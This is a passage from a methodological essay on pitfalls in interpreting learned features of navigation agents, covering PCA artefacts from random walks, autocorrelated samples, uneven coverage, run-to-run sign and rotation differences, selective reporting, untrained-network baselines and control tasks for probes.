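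The waves arise for the same reason as the sines and cosines of a turning panorama. When the covariance between the signals at two times depends only on the time between them, the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix are approximately waves, whatever the signals contain.

*PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) derives the principal components of a walk with random, independent steps in a space with many more dimensions than steps. Over a walk of n steps, the k-th component follows cos(πkt/n), where t is the step number, and explains 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first three components explain 61%, 15% and 7%. A simulation with 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched the predicted curves. Plotting one component against another gives a smooth, regular curve, even though every step is random. *The purposeful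 drunkard*, a forum post, applies this result to plots of how activations change from layer to layer in a neural network. If those changes are a random walk, the researcher has found no pattern.

Suppose a researcher records numbers that drift in this way while an agent walks once along a corridor at a steady speed. The first component is half a cosine wave over the length of the recording. A linear probe on it predicts the agent's location with an R² of 0.986, exactly as it would for an ideal slow feature, although the numbers have nothing to do with the corridor. The researcher can expose the error by having the agent walk back, because a location feature would return through its earlier values and a drifting one would not.

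A fixed encoder without memory can't drift, so drift is mainly a danger for agents with memory and for features recorded while NatureCNN is still learning. For a fixed encoder, a wave on the location map shows that the feature really depends on location, and a person can use it to read the coordinate. But the wave doesn't show that anything in the room repeats, because three stripes may come from the view changing smoothly across the floor, without three landmarks. A researcher can change the wall textures and see whether the stripes stay.

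Misaligned recordings can add components too. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives an example in which every neuron responds with the same bell-shaped curve z(t), scaled by a factor aᵢ, but with a small time shift τᵢ because the neurons come from different recording sessions. The response of neuron i is then approximately

aᵢ z(t) + aᵢ τᵢ z′(t)

where z′ is the slope of the curve. There is only one signal, but PCA finds a second component that resembles its slope. The same could happen if someone pooled features from several agents that walked the same route with slightly different timing. Aligning the recordings by pose instead of time removes the extra component.

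### Steps that are not independent

A test set of 80,000 steps sounds large enough to exclude chance, but neighbouring steps are nearly identical. For the correlation between a feature z and the coordinate x, N steps are worth about

N_eff = N / (1 + 2 Σ_k ρ_x(k) ρ_z(k))

independent samples, where ρ(k) is the correlation of a series with itself k steps later. Suppose both series change so slowly that the product of their autocorrelations takes 400 steps to fall to 37% of its starting value. The sum is then about 400, and the 80,000 steps are worth 100 samples.

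With 100 samples, two unrelated series typically have a correlation of about 0.1 in either direction, and the best of 512 unrelated features reaches about 0.3. Wrongly treating all 80,000 steps as independent would make a correlation of 0.3 appear to be 85 standard errors from zero. The best of 32 unrelated features reaches only about 0.23, so a search for the single best feature favours NatureCNN over the two smaller extractors.

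Economists face the same problem with slowly changing prices and incomes. *Spurious Relationships in High Dimensional Systems with Strong or Mild Persistence* (Gonzalo and Pitarakis, 2020) studies it in large sets of such series, including their principal components, and stresses how serious it is.

In Lange and colleagues' recordings, the danger is smaller for a feature that depends only on heading. If their agent chose its three actions equally often, the autocorrelation of cos φ fell to 37% within about 44 steps. For estimating a correlation with x, the 80,000 steps are then equivalent to at least 900 independent samples, and the strongest correlation with x among 512 such features would be about 0.11 by chance.

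A researcher can measure how high a correlation chance alone produces by shifting the whole sequence of poses against the features and repeating the entire search after every shift. If the best of 512 features often reaches a correlation of 0.3 with shifted poses, then 0.3 with the real poses is not evidence that the feature tracks pose. The researcher can also pick the feature on one random walk and measure its correlation on a second, where a feature that scored highest by chance drops to around 0.1.

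### Uneven visits

A feature that encodes only heading can look as if it encodes location when the agent tends to face different ways in different places. Suppose the agent faces only east or west. In the left half of the room it faces east on 80% of its visits, and in the right half it faces west on 80%. The feature cos φ is 1 for east and −1 for west, so its average is 0.6 on the left and −0.6 on the right. Its location map is mostly red on one side and mostly blue on the other, and a linear probe on it predicts x with an R² of 0.27.

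An agent that has learned its route to the target collects images unevenly across the environment. A random walk with frequent restarts, like the one Lange and colleagues used, reduces the problem but doesn't guarantee equal coverage near walls and in corners. PCA is also sensitive to coverage during training. If most of the images come from one room, the leading components mainly describe the differences between views of that room.

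In a simulator, a researcher can avoid using the agent's path by rendering every heading at every point of a grid. A grid of 20 × 20 positions with 24 headings each takes 9,600 images, far fewer than 80,000. On such a grid, cos φ has no correlation with x. The images also have no time order, so autocorrelation over time can't inflate the score. Neighbouring positions still look alike, so the probe's test positions should lie some distance from its training positions.

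### Signs, rotations and repeated runs

Five training runs may find the same features with different signs. If a researcher averages the five maps of one feature, the positive and negative versions partly cancel. With random signs, the average map keeps only 38% of the pattern's strength, so even a perfectly repeatable feature looks weak.

Rotations cause a similar error. If slow features follow the walls of a square room in one run and its diagonals in another, the first features of the two runs correlate at only 0.71, although both runs encode location equally well. Components with nearly equal variance or slowness can also swap places between runs, so feature 4 in one run corresponds to feature 5 in the next.

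Comparing whole sets of features is therefore safer. A researcher can use linear regression to predict each run's features from the other's. If the predictions are almost perfect in both directions, the runs agree, even if their features differ in sign, order or rotation. For maps, a convention such as making every feature positive at the north wall removes arbitrary differences in sign.

### Choosing the best run or the best picture

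Lange and colleagues described the behaviour of the best of five agents for each extractor and task, but their figures for all five show how typical it was. In WallGap, which had a limit of 300 steps, the five hSFA agents averaged 277 steps and the best averaged 184. The other four must therefore have averaged about 300, so they almost never reached the box. The agent that sometimes walked directly to the gap was the only one of the five with any real success.

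Selecting the run with the highest R² can also inflate the reported probe score. If R² varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of five runs will on average score 0.12 above the mean. This bias does not necessarily affect Lange and colleagues' NatureCNN agents, because they selected those agents for task performance.

The location maps show the first six features of each extractor, a fixed rule that prevents picking attractive examples. The maps split by heading show only one feature per extractor and follow no such rule, so one speckled NatureCNN component is weak evidence about the other 511.

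The remedy is to publish the scores of all runs and to decide how to choose features before looking at the maps. Anyone who chooses the most impressive feature should measure it on images they did not use to choose it.

### Place-like units in untrained networks

Even when a feature passes these checks, its location code may not come from training. Luo, Mok and Love, in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, looked for location and heading information in networks that were not trained to navigate. They placed a virtual agent in a square area inside a simulated laboratory and took first-person images at 289 locations, in 24 directions at each. They fed the images to two convolutional networks and a vision transformer, testing each network once after training on object recognition and once with random weights.

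Linear probes fitted on only 30% of the locations recovered location, heading and distance to the nearest wall far better than chance in every network, including the untrained ones. Many individual units also met criteria that neuroscientists use for place cells, head-direction cells and border cells, which respond near walls. Most of these units responded to a mix of several properties.

Removing the units that looked most like place cells hardly affected the recovery of location, and neither did removing the same number of random units. Tests for heading and walls gave the same result, so a unit with a convincing map was no more important to the probe than a random one. Removing the units with the largest probe weights did more damage, but the probes could still recover some information from the rest.

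Reviewers objected that only a small minority of place units were independent of heading, and that the criteria for classifying units seemed looser than those for real neurons. The activity of units that resembled head-direction cells also changed with location, and some border units apparently responded to a wall seen from one particular angle. One reviewer added that recovering position from many weakly tuned units isn't surprising, and that a test of the units' importance should remove them while the network performs a navigation task. Luo, Mok and Love replied that they offered the networks as a null hypothesis, not as a model of the brain.

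The objections weaken the claim about rats more than the lesson for artificial agents. A clear location map in a trained NatureCNN doesn't show that reward produced it, since a random network might contain a similar one. The comparison has to be quantitative, as the reviewers asked, with the same scores and selection rule applied to the trained network and to several untrained copies.

The finding may also help explain why the heading probe failed for NatureCNN. If random networks usually preserve heading, it would be surprising if the 512 features of a trained network contained no heading information. The reduction to 32 components is a more plausible cause, though the networks in this study were much larger and the laboratory had more visual detail than a Miniworld maze.

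### Control tasks for probes

Random labels can reveal how much of a probe's score comes from memorising, as noted earlier. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify the part of speech of each word from the internal numbers of the language model ELMo. They then gave every distinct word a random part of speech, the same wherever it occurred, and trained the probes again. A probe can solve this control task only by memorising words. Selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, in percentage points:

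| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network's accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's. Reducing the network to 10 hidden units barely lowered its accuracy and made it more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, did not reliably help.

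A control task for location can divide the floor into 400 cells, give each a random number, and test whether a linear probe can predict that number from new images taken in the same cells. With 32 features, the probe can explain at most 8% of the variance in these numbers on average, because 32 features can't form enough independent patterns over 400 cells. With 512 features, it could in principle explain all of the variance. The control task therefore shows how much of NatureCNN's score might come from its larger number of features.

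For quantities such as distance or angle, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses a ratio instead of a difference:

1 − (error on the real task / error on the control task)

The control task shuffles the true values among the inputs and averages the error over ten repeats. A heading probe with an average error of 5°, compared with 90° when the headings are shuffled, would score 0.94.

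Selectivity, the gap between a probe's scores on the real task and on a control task with random labels, can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a new kind of probe that scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. Judged by selectivity, it would have been the worst of the probes compared, but another test in the same study suggested otherwise. The study questions the assumption that a representation can't contain the information needed for random labels. If the representation identifies each word, a probe can use that to look up any label.

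Location features can cause the same problem. If there were 400 features, each equal to 1 in its own cell of the floor and 0 elsewhere, a person could read the agent's cell at a glance. But a linear probe could assign any number to any cell, so it would perfectly predict even numbers assigned to the cells at random, and its selectivity would be about zero. Low selectivity is therefore not enough reason to dismiss features without inspecting them.

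A good control also has to preserve any shortcut the probe might use. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether transplanting an internal state of a language model will succeed. Transplants of states from early in the model's reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early a state comes. One control shuffles the labels only among states from the same position, which preserves the link between position and success. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

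The equivalent for an agent is to shuffle headings only among images from the same small cell of the floor. In the example of uneven visits, a feature that encodes only the side of the room predicts cos φ with an R² of 0.36. It scores the same after the shuffle, because each cell keeps its share of east-facing visits. If a feature encodes heading itself, its score is much lower after the shuffle, because the headings no longer match the images.
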